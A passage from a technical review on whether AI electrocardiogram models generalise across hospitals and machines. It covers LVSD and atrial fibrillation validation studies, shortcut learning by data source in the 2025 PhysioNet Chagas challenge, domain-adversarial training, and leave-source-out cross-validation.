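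Case mix could still matter through training, since a network learns from the patients its hospital treats. Subgroup scores cannot show whether it does. *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* gives some evidence against demographic make-up as the cause, because a foundation model kept its accuracy when the demographic balance of its training data changed. But that model had first trained on 983,200 ECGs, and such broad pretraining may have given it protection that the Keio network lacked.

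The four hospitals used the same threshold and the same 14-day window, which removes the most obvious differences in how they defined the disease, but they may still have measured ejection fraction differently. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* that ejection fractions from ultrasound vary with the equipment and the observer, and that this can affect both a model's training and how well it transfers. The four-hospital study had no second measurement to check its ejection fractions against.

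Yagi and colleagues suspected the ECG machines, particularly each manufacturer's method of noise reduction, but couldn't test this because no hospital had ECGs from several vendors, so a change of vendor was always a change of hospital too. The lopsided result doesn't rule out the machines. The Brigham network's 0.915 at Keio means that Keio's recordings contain the signs of LVSD that this network uses, but the Keio network may have come to depend on some detail that Keio's machines preserve and the American ones weaken.

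Vendor and hospital are still hard to separate in recent work. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (2026) reports results by vendor, and the better of its two models scored 0.944 on GE recordings and 0.876 on Philips recordings. Only Grady Memorial Hospital used Philips, so the Philips score is that hospital's score.

A network trained at a single hospital gains nothing from recognising that hospital, so none of this is evidence of a shortcut. A subtler shortcut is possible, since sicker patients may be recorded on wards that use different machines or filter settings, much as Zech and colleagues found with portable X-rays. A network could learn to associate those differences with disease and then fail at another hospital. But performance could drop in the same way if the network had learned only real signs of disease, from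 too few patients or from signals filtered differently from those at the other hospital.

### Models that moved to other machines

Several models have kept most of their accuracy on another company's system, though seldom in every test.

| Model and home system | Target | AUROC at home | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Philips | Ejection fraction below 35% | 0.94 | Columbia (GE) 0.88; UK Biobank (GE) about 0.73 |
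| Wake Forest, GE | Ejection fraction below 40% | 0.90 | Memphis (Epiphany) 0.92 |
| Wake Forest, GE | Ejection fraction from 40% to 49% | 0.81 | Memphis 0.76 |
| Wake Forest, GE | Heart failure with an ejection fraction of 50% or more | 0.80 | Memphis 0.73 |
| New York University, ECG only | Intermittent atrial fibrillation | 0.83 | Suburban New York 0.84; Greece 0.67 |
| New York University, ECG and clinical data | Intermittent atrial fibrillation | 0.89 | Suburban New York 0.90; Greece 0.85 |

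The Stanford researchers trained a network on 20,269 ECGs and tested it on 36,975 patients at the Columbia medical centre in New York. It scored 0.88, a good result after a change of vendor, city and patients, but the researchers' choice of signal preparation helped slightly. At each outside site they tried eight ways of preparing the signal, with and without frequency filtering, baseline-drift removal and per-lead normalisation, and reported the best result. A hospital would need its own confirmed diagnoses to make that choice.

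They also built a much simpler model from five standard measurements, including the heart rate, the duration of the QRS complex and the height of the T wave in one lead. It is a useful control because five numbers carry far fewer traces of a machine's filtering than a whole signal does. At Columbia, the simple model's score fell from 0.86 to 0.80, the same 0.06 drop as the network's. The cause therefore seems more likely to be something that affects both models, such as patients who are harder to classify or different ultrasound practice, than a machine effect peculiar to the network.

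The pattern was reversed at UK Biobank, where the simple model lost only 0.03 and the network lost about 0.2. None of the eight preparations corrected the network's loss. The Stanford team suspected a difference in signal processing but could not see one in the recordings. The scores are uncertain because only 96 of the 34,280 mostly healthy volunteers had LVSD, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the network's loss. Columbia and UK Biobank both used GE machines, so the vendor is a poor guide to whether a model will transfer.

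The Wake Forest model, which Karabayir and Akbilgic also describe, was trained on more than a million ECGs. In Memphis, its performance did not drop for clearly reduced ejection fractions, but it fell by 0.05 and 0.07 for the two milder conditions. If the new system had badly damaged the signal, performance on the first task should have fallen too. The milder conditions probably leave fainter signs in the ECG, which a change in filtering or in the patients can disturb more easily. A version of the model that used only lead I dropped less on the milder conditions, from 0.78 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 0.74. Karabayir and Akbilgic suggest that using a single limb lead leaves less room for misplaced electrodes.

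In *Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation*, Tarabanis, Koesmahargyo and colleagues (2025) studied atrial fibrillation that comes and goes. They collected 157,192 ECGs recorded during normal rhythm and trained networks on about 70% of them. The outside institutions all used different machines. The best network also received the clinical information used in an established risk score, such as age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses. The team presents the results as evidence that this network works across regions and equipment.

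The ECG-only network performed as well at the suburban practices as at the hospital where it was trained. In Greece, the clinical score alone reached 0.86, so the combined network's 0.85 is weak evidence that its ECG analysis transferred. The ECG-only network fell by 0.16 to 0.67 there. Sampling error with 306 patients is about 0.06 in either direction, too small to explain that drop.

Tarabanis and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the larger share of Greek patients with atrial fibrillation, 41% against 29% in their own test set. But the AUROC is calculated from pairs of one patient with the condition and one without, so a larger share does not by itself lower it. They prefer the area under the precision–recall curve, on which the ECG-only network scored slightly higher in Greece (0.56) than in their own test set (0.54). Random guessing scores about the share of patients with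 the condition on that measure, so the network beat guessing by 0.15 in Greece and by 0.25 in their own test set. The Greek ECGs could also come from any time before or after an episode, whereas the training ECGs came from within 90 days of one, so the definition of a case had again changed along with the machines and the patients.

### Four LVSD models on the same patients

Published AUROCs are hard to compare when each model is tested on different patients. Croon, Boonstra and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram Models for Detection of Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (2026), found 35 studies describing 51 LVSD models, all with reported AUROCs above 0.80. They judged the risk of bias to be high, mainly because the studies described their patients poorly and lacked independent external tests. They asked the developers for their models and received them from four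 groups, in Korea, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands.

The team ran the four models on patients at Amsterdam UMC with both an ECG and a cardiac MRI scan. The AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 across all 1,203 patients, and from 0.87 to 0.96 in a less complex subgroup, where 15% had LVSD. Accuracy was slightly lower in atrial fibrillation and in ECGs with a wide QRS complex. The 2025 preprint, *AI-ECG for LVSD detection*, reports the same ranges for 1,306 patients.

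No model's performance fell drastically in Amsterdam, even though the models were trained on very different populations. But the best and worst scored 0.10 apart on identical recordings, a wider gap than the one between the Brigham and Keio networks. As in the four-hospital study, how and where developers train a model makes a large difference that they may not see in their own tests. The four models are also a small sample of the 51 and may perform better than the rest, since developers who trust their model have more reason to share it.

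External scores also depend on which recordings a model accepts. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested a commercial product at four American sites and found an AUROC of 0.92, with 84.5% of cases detected. They had drawn 16,000 patients, but 2,040 of the ECGs did not meet the software's input requirements. According to Bollmann and colleagues, the share of cases detected falls to 76.5% when those patients are counted. Rejecting ECGs in unfamiliar formats prevents errors on them, but this protects the software's AUROC more than it helps those patients, who get no result.

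### Two ECGs from one patient

When a model is tested at a different hospital, both the patients and the ECG machines change. A person's age, body build and medical history stay the same between two ECGs taken a day apart, and the state of their heart muscle usually does too. If a model scores the two ECGs very differently, the cause must be the recording or a short-term change in the patient.

*Reliability of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography* applies this idea to 1,118,263 pairs of ECGs from five hospitals and an outpatient network in one American health system. The ECGs in each pair were recorded at most 30 days apart, and typically one day apart. Six convolutional networks each screened for one structural heart disease, such as LVSD or a faulty valve. A seventh model combined their outputs into a single result for whether any of these diseases was present.

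Agreement between the two scores is measurable with the concordance correlation coefficient,

CCC = 2·s₁₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average first and second scores, s₁² and s₂² their variances, and s₁₂ their covariance. It equals 1 only if both scores match for everybody. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a second machine adds 0.1 to every one of them. The ordinary correlation would stay at 1, but the CCC would fall to 0.08/0.09, or 0.89. For the yes-or-no result, the study uses Cohen's kappa, the agreement beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most that is possible.

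| Model | CCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Networks for single diseases | 0.78–0.88 | 0.57–0.72 |
| Combined model | 0.89–0.92 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Combined model, both ECGs from outpatients | 0.89–0.94 | 0.78–0.84 |

The combined model was more consistent, probably because random errors in the six networks partly cancel out. But among outpatients it gave the same yes-or-no answer in only 89–92% of pairs, so about one patient in ten would have received a different result on another day.

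Predictions were less stable for ECGs recorded during inpatient stays. A pair of ECGs counted as unstable if their predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.5. Compared with two outpatient ECGs, the odds of instability were 1.60 times as high when one ECG came from an inpatient stay and 1.91 times as high when both did. The higher odds for two inpatient ECGs suggest that illness, treatment or recording conditions on the ward matter more than a switch between ward and clinic equipment. If the switch were the main cause, the mixed pairs should have been the least stable.

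The models read pictures of ECGs instead of the stored voltages, and the combined model's results were stable across digital, printed and photographed layouts. This is reassuring for clinics that keep ECGs on paper. It is a weaker test of whether the models depend on how the ECG was recorded, because a photograph of a printout still carries the effects of the original electrode placement and filtering.

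High agreement also does not rule out a shortcut, because a model that only recognised the hospital would give both ECGs the same score whenever the patient returned to the same one. To detect reliance on the machine, researchers would need pairs of ECGs from patients who moved from machine A to machine B, and pairs from patients who stayed on one machine. If scores rose from A to B by more than they drifted on a single machine, the difference would come from the equipment, provided that doctors had not chosen the machine according to how ill the patient was.

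*Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that deliberately changed recording conditions on a commercial ECG machine, which sorts people into four risk classes. Without deliberate changes, agreement between repeat recordings was 0.72 within four minutes and 0.47 over fifteen minutes, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Some of the differences between hospitals may therefore be no larger than a model's ordinary variation within one person. Moving the chest electrodes up or down made jumps of two or three classes more common, as did moving the left leg electrode to the torso, but noise in the recording did not. At least for this model, a department's habits in placing electrodes could shift its patients' risk scores even if their hearts were no different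 from those of other patients.

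## The 2025 Chagas disease competition, where source and diagnosis coincided

The Brigham and Keio networks were each trained on data from a single hospital, so recognising the source could not have helped them. By contrast, the training data for a public competition in 2025 came from three collections. Two of these each contained only one diagnosis, so a model could label their recordings correctly by recognising the source.

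The George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge is an annual contest in which teams write open-source programs for a medical problem. In 2025, they had to identify people with Chagas disease from twelve-lead ECGs. Chagas disease is a parasitic infection spread mainly by insects in Latin America. Most infected people have no symptoms for years. *Screening for Chagas disease from the electrocardiogram using a deep neural network* (Jidling, Gedon and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20–40% of infected people develop Chagas cardiomyopathy, damage to the heart that can cause heart failure and abnormal rhythms. Blood tests detect the infection, but Brazil can test only about 5% of the people at risk. A program that reads ECGs could help decide whom to test first.

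The competition drew 111 teams and more than 1,300 entries, according to the organisers' final account, *Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Saghafi and colleagues, 2026).

### The training data

| | CODE-15% | SaMi-Trop | PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Brazil, 2010–2016 | Brazil, 2011–2012 | Germany, 1989–1996 |
| ECGs | 335,621 | 1,631 | 21,779 |
| Readings per second | 400 | 400 | 500 |
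| Usual length | 7.3 or 10.2 seconds | 7.3 or 10.2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Share with Chagas disease | 1.92% | 100% | 0% |
| Basis of the diagnosis | Patient's own report | Blood tests | Assumed, because the disease is not endemic in Europe |

Only CODE-15% contains both infected and uninfected people, and its labels are the least reliable. A team that wanted more reliable labels had to take its infected cases from SaMi-Trop and its uninfected ones from PTB-XL. These two datasets differ in country, decade, sampling rate and mains frequency.

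Some of the clues could be found without analysing the signal. The competition's web page, PhysioNet's *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, shows a sample file's header, which lists the sampling rate, the number of readings and, on the last line, the collection the file came from.

### How far a ranking by source gets

The competition score is the share of all Chagas cases that a program ranks in the top 5% of recordings, meaning the top ⌊0.05·n⌋ of n recordings. A random ranking scores about 0.05 on average. If several recordings tie at the cutoff, the score is the average over all ways of breaking the tie.

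Consider a program that recognises the collection perfectly and knows nothing about the heart. It ranks SaMi-Trop first, CODE-15% second and PTB-XL last.

- The pooled training data hold 359,031 ECGs, so the list has 17,951 places.
- SaMi-Trop fills the first 1,631 places, all of them with cases.
- CODE-15% fills the other 16,320 places at random, and 1.92% of those, about 313, are cases.
- The pool contains about 8,075 cases, so the score is (1,631 + 313)/8,075, or 0.24.

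That is almost five times the score of random ranking. The AUROC of the same ranking is only 0.63, because most of the cases are in CODE-15%, where the program cannot distinguish them from healthy people. The shortcut raises the competition score more because that score depends only on the top of the list, where the SaMi-Trop recordings are. Leaving out PTB-XL hardly changes the result, since its German recordings were not near the top.

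Researchers still use this pool. *Leveraging Cardiac Imaging to Improve ECG-Based Detection of Chagas Disease* (2026) evaluates an encoder on CODE-15% and SaMi-Trop, and adds PTB-XL to compare the encoder with the competition's winner. The encoder was pretrained on British ECGs and heart scans. Any score on this pool should be compared with 0.24 as well as 0.05.

A model may not learn to separate SaMi-Trop from CODE-15%, because both collections came through the same telehealth network in Minas Gerais. Jidling and colleagues had trained a model on larger versions of the two, drawing half of every training batch from each. Their internal test set was one-third SaMi-Trop, where about 93% of ECGs came from infected patients, and two-thirds CODE. If they drew the CODE recordings at random, a model that recognized the source perfectly would have had an AUROC of about 0.96 on that set. Theirs scored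 0.80, so it cannot have separated the two collections well, although doing so would have lowered its training loss.

### How the organisers hid the source

Reyna and colleagues tested whether they could identify an ECG's source from its signal. They resampled every lead to 250 readings per second, normalised it, and measured how its power was spread over frequencies. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then sorted 1,200 ECGs into the three public collections and three hidden ones. It distinguished the collections well, though it confused two of the hidden ones, REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3, with each other. The most useful frequencies were 0–3 hertz, 50–70 hertz and 115–125 hertz. The last two bands contain Brazil's 60-hertz mains hum and its first overtone at 120 hertz, which have nothing to do with Chagas disease. The lowest band is harder to interpret because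 it contains both baseline drift and part of the T wave.

In June 2025, the organisers warned in PhysioNet Challenge's *(Mis)using features that are noncasually correlated with the Challenge labels* (2025) that many early entries had learned such clues, including the collections' names and sampling rates, or subtler features such as the power around 50 and 60 hertz. Some participants asked for the public data to be resampled. The organisers declined because resampling would not have hidden the differences and they wanted to see how teams would handle the problem.

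They removed the zero padding but kept each recording at its original length, so a recording of exactly ten seconds was still more likely to come from Germany.

The main protection was the hidden data, which came from three Brazilian collections that were absent from training. Blood tests had established who was infected in all three. In the official phase, teams could submit up to ten programs for scoring on the validation set, which was part of REDS-II. The organisers then scored one program per team on the test set, which consisted of SaMi-Trop 3, ELSA-Brasil and the rest of REDS-II. They scored each collection separately and averaged the results. Within a single collection, the ranking that scored 0.24 on the public pool would score only 0.05.

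They also changed the hidden recordings themselves. In their 2026 account, Reyna and colleagues list these changes:

- a random scale and offset for the stored numbers, with the voltages they represent unchanged;
- faint noise from baseline drift, electrode movement or muscle activity;
- a filter setting drawn from 40–55, 60–75 or 80–90 hertz, to imitate different machines;
- a sampling rate drawn from eight values between 300 and 1,000 readings per second;
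- new random file names, with no mention of the source.

The random changes penalise a program that relies on such cues, because they move patients up or down its ranking for reasons unrelated to the disease. The changes had to be applied in the same way to infected and uninfected patients, because altering only the uninfected patients' recordings would have created a new shortcut. The added noise was a mild test, however, since its amplitude was at most about 1% of the signal's.

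About half of the original REDS-II recordings and 28.5% of those in SaMi-Trop 3 came from infected patients. To lower both shares to about 2%, the rate in ELSA-Brasil, the organisers made many slightly different copies of the uninfected patients' recordings. This makes the test sets less informative than their size suggests. The REDS-II test set grew from 560 recordings to 13,720, but its 13,440 negative recordings are copies of only 280, about 48 of each. Copies of just 14 or 15 original recordings could fill all 686 places in its top 5%. A program's score on REDS-II therefore depends heavily on how it ranks a few uninfected people.

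### Results on the hidden data

*Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) gives the median team score and the scores of the three highest-ranked teams.

| Hidden data | Median | Biomed-Cardio (1st) | DlaskaLabMUI (2nd) | AIChagas (3rd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDS-II, validation | 0.279 | 0.445 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| REDS-II, test | 0.275 | 0.468 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
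| SaMi-Trop 3, test | 0.236 | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0.329 |
| ELSA-Brasil, test | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.129 |
| Mean of the three test scores | | 0.323 | 0.283 | 0.280 |

The winner's lead over the second team comes almost entirely from REDS-II, the test set with the least precise scores of the three. REDS-II has 280 positive recordings, so sampling error alone can shift a score by about 0.06 in either direction. An ensemble the organisers later built from the best entries scored 0.389 on REDS-II and 0.146 on ELSA-Brasil.

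Of the three collections, ELSA-Brasil is the closest to real screening, and there the median program found only twice as many cases as random testing. The organisers attribute this mainly to the patients. ELSA-Brasil recruited civil servants, and few of those infected had any heart disease, whereas many infected patients in the other two collections had cardiomyopathy. The organisers attribute the smaller drop on SaMi-Trop 3 to different ECG machines and clinical practices.

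Jidling and colleagues' results support the first explanation. Their network, trained before the competition, had an AUROC of 0.68 on REDS-II and 0.59 on ELSA-Brasil. When they counted only patients with cardiomyopathy as cases, the AUROCs rose to 0.82 and 0.77. The gap between the collections shrank from 0.09 to 0.05, and the uncertainty ranges of the two higher AUROCs overlap widely.

Their patient counts also allow a rough estimate of how much severity affects the competition score. A hypothetical program could rank everyone with cardiomyopathy first and everyone else at random. In ELSA-Brasil, 46 of the 280 infected people had cardiomyopathy, so the program would find those 46 and about 11 others by chance, for a score of 0.20. In REDS-II, 149 of 348 infected patients had cardiomyopathy. If the share was the same in the competition's test recordings, the program would score about 0.45.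 The difference in severity alone would therefore lower its score by 55%, compared with the 64% fall in the median score of the real programs.

Differences in recording equipment are therefore not needed to explain most of the drop on ELSA-Brasil. The original sampling rate cannot explain it either, because REDS-II and ELSA-Brasil were both stored at 300 readings per second. The labels may account for part of the remaining drop. ELSA-Brasil counted people as infected after one positive blood test, while REDS-II required two different tests to agree. If a single test wrongly flagged 5 in every 1,000 uninfected people, about 67 of ELSA-Brasil's 280 cases would be false positives, which an ECG program could find only by chance.

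Equipment is a more plausible explanation for the lower scores on SaMi-Trop 3, which mixes recordings at 300, 500, 600 and 1,000 readings per second. But the median score there was only 14% below the REDS-II test score, and a slightly smaller share of patients with cardiomyopathy would produce the same drop. None of these comparisons between hidden collections shows how much the programs relied on a shortcut. The gap between a team's scores on the public and hidden data, together with what the team did to close it, is better evidence.

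### Domain-adversarial training

Several teams tried to make their networks forget the source. The usual method is domain-adversarial training, in which "domain" means the source. It adds a second head to the network and works as follows:

1. The task head predicts the diagnosis from the encoder's embedding, and the domain head predicts the source from the same embedding.
2. Training adjusts each head to reduce its own error.
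3. The encoder also receives a correction from each head. The correction from the task head arrives unchanged, but a gradient reversal layer multiplies the one from the domain head by −λ.

A gradient gives the direction in which changing the network's values would increase an error most quickly, and ordinary training takes small steps the opposite way. With θ for the encoder's values, η for the step size, and L_task and L_source for the errors of the two heads, each step is

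θ ← θ − η·(∂L_task/∂θ − λ·∂L_source/∂θ).

The minus sign inside the brackets makes the encoder increase the domain head's error. During training, the domain head learns to use any remaining traces of the source, while the encoder learns to remove them. If training succeeds, the embedding can still be used to predict the diagnosis but not the source.

This fails when source and diagnosis coincide. If every case comes from SaMi-Trop and every healthy example from PTB-XL, predicting the source and predicting the disease are the same task, so an embedding with no information about the source would have none about the diagnosis. Any real sign of Chagas disease also helps the domain head, whose correction pushes the encoder to remove that sign. With λ = 1 and two identical heads, the terms in the brackets cancel and the encoder learns nothing.

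Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Adversarial Pretrained Encoder for ECG-Based Chagas Disease Screening*, left out CODE-15% because its patients had reported their own diagnoses. They trained on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL alone, so source and diagnosis coincided. To make the recordings as uniform as possible, they kept eight leads, cut a seven-second piece from the middle of each ECG, filtered it to 0.5–45 hertz, resampled it to 500 readings per second and normalised it. A network trained to separate Chagas from non-Chagas recordings still overfitted quickly, which they took as a sign of hidden differences between the collections, probably from the equipment or electrode placement.

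Their workaround was to give the task head four classes instead of two. Doctors' annotations divided each collection into normal and abnormal ECGs:

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| SaMi-Trop (Chagas) | 286 | 1,345 |
| PTB-XL (no Chagas) | 9,514 | 12,285 |

Both collections contain normal and abnormal ECGs, so the encoder can learn to tell these apart without encoding the source. The domain head is still trained to identify the collection. The λ in the reversal layer rose during training to a maximum of 0.5. The team also multiplied the domain head's error by λ, so the reversed correction reached the encoder at no more than a quarter of its full strength. To score a new ECG, the network added 0.2 times the probability of "Chagas, normal" to 0.8 times the probability of "Chagas, abnormal".

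The four classes protect general signs of heart disease from removal, but each class still lies entirely within one collection. To tell an abnormal ECG with Chagas disease from an abnormal ECG without it, the network must still separate SaMi-Trop from PTB-XL, and the domain head still discourages any feature that does so. The training data contain no examples from which the network could learn which differences between the two groups come from the parasite. Abnormal ECGs are also more common in SaMi-Trop (82%) than in PTB-XL (56%), so even the protected information is correlated with the source.

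### Checking the local score of 0.824

Dong and colleagues report an average competition score of 0.824 in five-fold cross-validation on the public data, with 0.852 in the best fold. Their preprint gives 0.270 for the hidden data, but the final paper replaces this with an official test score of 0.173, which ranked 31st of 41 teams. The 0.270 was probably the score on the hidden validation set, because preprints were due in August 2025 and test scores came out in September.

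The fall is measured from a local score of 0.824, which is impossible on these data under the official definition. If the share of cases, π, exceeds 5%, a list of 5% of the recordings can contain at most 0.05/π of the cases. The two collections together hold 23,430 ECGs, of which 1,631 (6.96%) are cases. The list has 1,171 places, so even a perfect ranking would score only 1,171/1,631, or 0.72.

Dong and colleagues do not explain how they got the figure. They may have counted only the abnormal SaMi-Trop recordings as cases, which would raise the ceiling to 0.87. This would fit the scoring formula, which gives a normal ECG from a patient with Chagas disease a probability of at most about 0.2. They also excluded incomplete recordings, but this would make 0.824 possible only if it removed more than 200 recordings from SaMi-Trop and almost none from PTB-XL.

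Even a correctly calculated local score would be a poor measure of diagnostic ability here, because a program that only distinguished Brazilian recordings from German ones would reach the maximum score, whatever that is. On the hidden data, where about 2% of recordings are cases, the maximum is 1 and recognising the source is useless. The scores of 0.824 and 0.173 therefore measure different quantities, and the difference between them does not show how much the shortcut reduced accuracy.

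Dong and colleagues list hidden scores of 0.173 on SaMi-Trop 3 and 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil. The average over the three collections was also 0.173, which implies a score of about 0.25 on REDS-II. Compared with other teams' entries, the network was at the median on ELSA-Brasil, a little below it on REDS-II and well below it on SaMi-Trop 3. Domain-adversarial training did not give it an advantage over the typical entry. It is unclear whether the method helped at all, because there is no comparison with a version trained on the same data with the domain head switched off.

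### Other ways to break the link

In *Detecting Chagas Disease from the ECG with Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Haidamous, Hempel and colleagues (2025) from the Technical University of Darmstadt trained the domain head to predict whether a recording came from CODE-15% or PTB-XL, using only recordings labelled negative. Since none of these patients counted as infected, the difference between the two groups could not be Chagas disease.

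The idea is sound, but the choice of labels undermined it. The team did not trust the self-reported diagnoses, so they labelled only the normal ECGs from CODE-15% as negative. They used all the ECGs from PTB-XL as negatives, including the abnormal ones. Any abnormal ECG among the negatives therefore came from PTB-XL. The domain head could use signs of heart disease to identify the source, and gradient reversal would push the encoder to discard those signs. The entry scored 0.350 on the validation set and 0.144 on the test set. Haidamous and colleagues blame their frozen foundation model, which could not adapt to Brazilian ECGs.

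Wang, Syversen and colleagues (2025), a team from Leeds and Cambridge, used more sources in *Two-Stage Domain Adversarial Learning to Identify Chagas Disease from ECG*. They first trained on CODE-15%, which has both infected and uninfected patients, and also gave the domain head ECGs from several other collections without their diagnoses. They trained the encoder to make the domain head's predictions as even as possible across the sources, instead of reversing the gradient. Source and diagnosis did not coincide in this stage because every Chagas label came from the same collection. In the second stage they trained on more reliable labels, with cases from SaMi-Trop and negatives from PTB-XL and other collections, so source and diagnosis coincided again.

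They tried the second stage with the encoder free to change and with the encoder frozen. For the architecture they finally submitted, the results were:

| Encoder in the second stage | Local score | Hidden validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 0.793 | 0.231 |
| Free, with a weak penalty for departing from the first stage | 0.760 | 0.234 |
| Frozen | 0.627 | 0.338 |

Freezing the encoder made the local score much worse and the hidden score much better. This is the clearest sign in the competition that networks relied on the source. All three rows used the same data and architecture, so differences between the patients cannot explain why the order reversed. The unfrozen encoder evidently learned features that separated the collections and were of little use elsewhere. But these are single runs, and the pattern was weaker with a larger architecture, where the penalty worked better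 than freezing (0.294 against 0.254). Every version used domain-adversarial training, so the table does not show the effect of that training.

The frozen version scored 0.250 on the test set and came 7th. On ELSA-Brasil it ranked first among all teams with 0.164, or about 46 of the 280 cases, compared with 35 for the overall winner.

The winning team, from KU Leuven in Belgium, made the suspected cue unreliable instead of using a domain head. *Detecting Chagas Disease Using a Vision Transformer-based ECG Foundation Model* (Van Santvliet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how they added artificial mains hum to a random half of the recordings during training, at a frequency within 0.2 hertz of either 50 or 60. The hum's phase varied, and its strength ranged from about 3% to 18% of the signal's amplitude. They also added its second and third harmonics. Brazilian and German ECGs could then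 carry each other's mains frequency, which made the frequency a weaker clue to the source. Random cropping and shifting also made the recording's length a weaker clue, and resampling everything to 100 readings per second removed the difference in sampling rate.

Their treatment of uncertain labels worked in the opposite direction, creating a new incentive for a network to learn the source. They set the target to 1 for SaMi-Trop and 0 for PTB-XL, but to 0.8 and 0.2 for the self-reported cases and non-cases in CODE-15%. A network could then reduce its training error by recognising whether a healthy person's ECG was Brazilian or German.

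The entry scored 0.490 locally, 0.445 on the validation set and 0.323 on the test set. An early version, which already used cropping and shifting, had scored 0.395 on the validation set. The later changes raised the local score by only 2.7 percentage points, as one would expect if they mainly reduced reliance on the source. Artificial hum was one of these changes, but Van Santvliet and colleagues did not test it separately. Its effect may have been small, since a signal sampled 100 times per second cannot properly represent hum at 50 hertz or above.

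An even simpler approach is to leave out the German data. In *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms*, Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026) pretrained a network on American ECGs to predict the results of blood tests, such as markers of heart strain, and then trained it to detect Chagas disease using only CODE-15% and SaMi-Trop. The network came 5th with a test score of 0.269. Their larger models did better in cross-validation but not on the hidden validation set.

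Discarding suspicious features one at a time worked less well. Dupont and Povinelli showed in *On Spurious Features When Predicting Chagas* that the power at 50 and 60 hertz, used as a single feature, predicts the Chagas label better than chance. They then trained a small model on each candidate feature and dropped the feature if the model's errors differed between collections for patients with the same label. Their two entries scored 0.091 and 0.150. The test may have been too strict. SaMi-Trop's patients had cardiomyopathy and many of the infected people in CODE-15% probably did not, so a model trained on a real sign of heart damage would also make different errors in the two collections.

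| Team | Main measure against the shortcut | Local | Hidden validation | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Santvliet and colleagues | Artificial mains hum, cropping, resampling | 0.490 | 0.445 | 0.323 |
| Stenhede and Ranjbar | No German data | 0.439 | 0.412 | 0.269 |
| Wang and colleagues | Extra sources, frozen encoder | 0.627 | 0.338 | 0.250 |
| Dong and colleagues | Domain head with four classes | 0.824 | 0.270 | 0.173 |
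| Haidamous and colleagues | Domain head on negatives only | 0.585 | 0.350 | 0.144 |

The teams calculated their local scores on different selections of the public data, so the scores in that column cannot be compared between teams. Still, the two teams with the lowest local scores did best on the hidden data. They and the Leeds team also trained on the self-reported diagnoses in CODE-15%, which the other two had rejected as unreliable. Those labels contain errors, but they come from infected and uninfected people in the same collection, so a network cannot use the source to tell the two groups apart. The five entries differ in many other ways, so they cannot prove that training on these labels is why those two teams did best.

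## Cross-validation that leaves out a whole hospital

The Chagas organisers could expose shortcuts because they had three collections that no team had seen. Most developers have no hidden data, but if their recordings come from several hospitals, they can set aside those from one hospital and treat them as new.

### Splitting four hospitals in two ways

Suppose hospitals A, B, C and D each supply 1,000 ECGs. K-fold cross-validation with K = 4 shuffles all 4,000 and splits them into four equal folds, so each fold holds about 250 ECGs from every hospital. Each round trains the model on three folds and tests it on the fourth. Each fold is the test set once, and the four scores are averaged. Leave-source-out cross-validation also has four rounds, but each hospital is its own fold. The first round trains on B, C and D and tests on A, the second trains on A, C and D and tests on B, and so on.

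Suppose the disease rates are 30% at A and 5% at B, as in the earlier example, with 20% at C and 10% at D. A model that uses only the hospital's identity ranks patients from A first, then C, D and B. Its AUROC is about 0.70 in every round of K-fold, because every test fold contains the same four hospitals with the same rates. Under leave-source-out, all the test patients come from one unfamiliar hospital, so its AUROC is 0.5, as at the third hospital in the earlier example.

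In K-fold cross-validation, using the shortcut raises a model's score because the test compares patients from different hospitals, all of which are in the training data. Calculating the K-fold AUROC within each hospital would remove that advantage. The result would still overestimate performance at a new hospital, because the model could have learned each training hospital's filters and labelling habits. K-fold is the appropriate test if the model will only be used at hospitals A, B, C and D.

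Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, worked out what each method estimates when the sources are random draws from a larger population. Leave-source-out estimates the expected error at a new source for a model trained on all but one of the available sources. It therefore slightly overestimates the error of the final model, which is trained on all of them. K-fold estimates the expected error at a source already represented in the training data.

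### Making five collections comparable

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues measured how far each method's estimates were from the truth. They combined the public data of the 2021 PhysioNet Challenge with a collection from Shandong Provincial Hospital in China, for a total of 103,438 ECGs. They merged databases that shared an origin, leaving five sources. The shares in the table were calculated from their label counts.

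| Source | Country | ECGs | Sinus (normal) rhythm | Atrial fibrillation | Atrial flutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman and Ningbo | China | 43,814 | 19% | 4.1% | 18.4% |
| CPSC, from 11 hospitals | China | 6,110 | 15% | 22.5% | 0.9% |
| Georgia | United States | 8,892 | 20% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| PTB and PTB-XL | Mainly Germany | 21,348 | 85% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Shandong | China | 23,274 | 72% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

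The two datasets used different diagnostic codes, so the team worked with two cardiologists to translate between them. They kept 17 labels, each occurring at least 50 times in at least four sources. Shandong's codes do not indicate whether an abnormal ECG is in sinus rhythm, so the team trained a small statistical model on the other sources to predict the rhythm from the remaining diagnoses. The reference label for sinus rhythm is therefore a prediction for about 9,400 Shandong ECGs.

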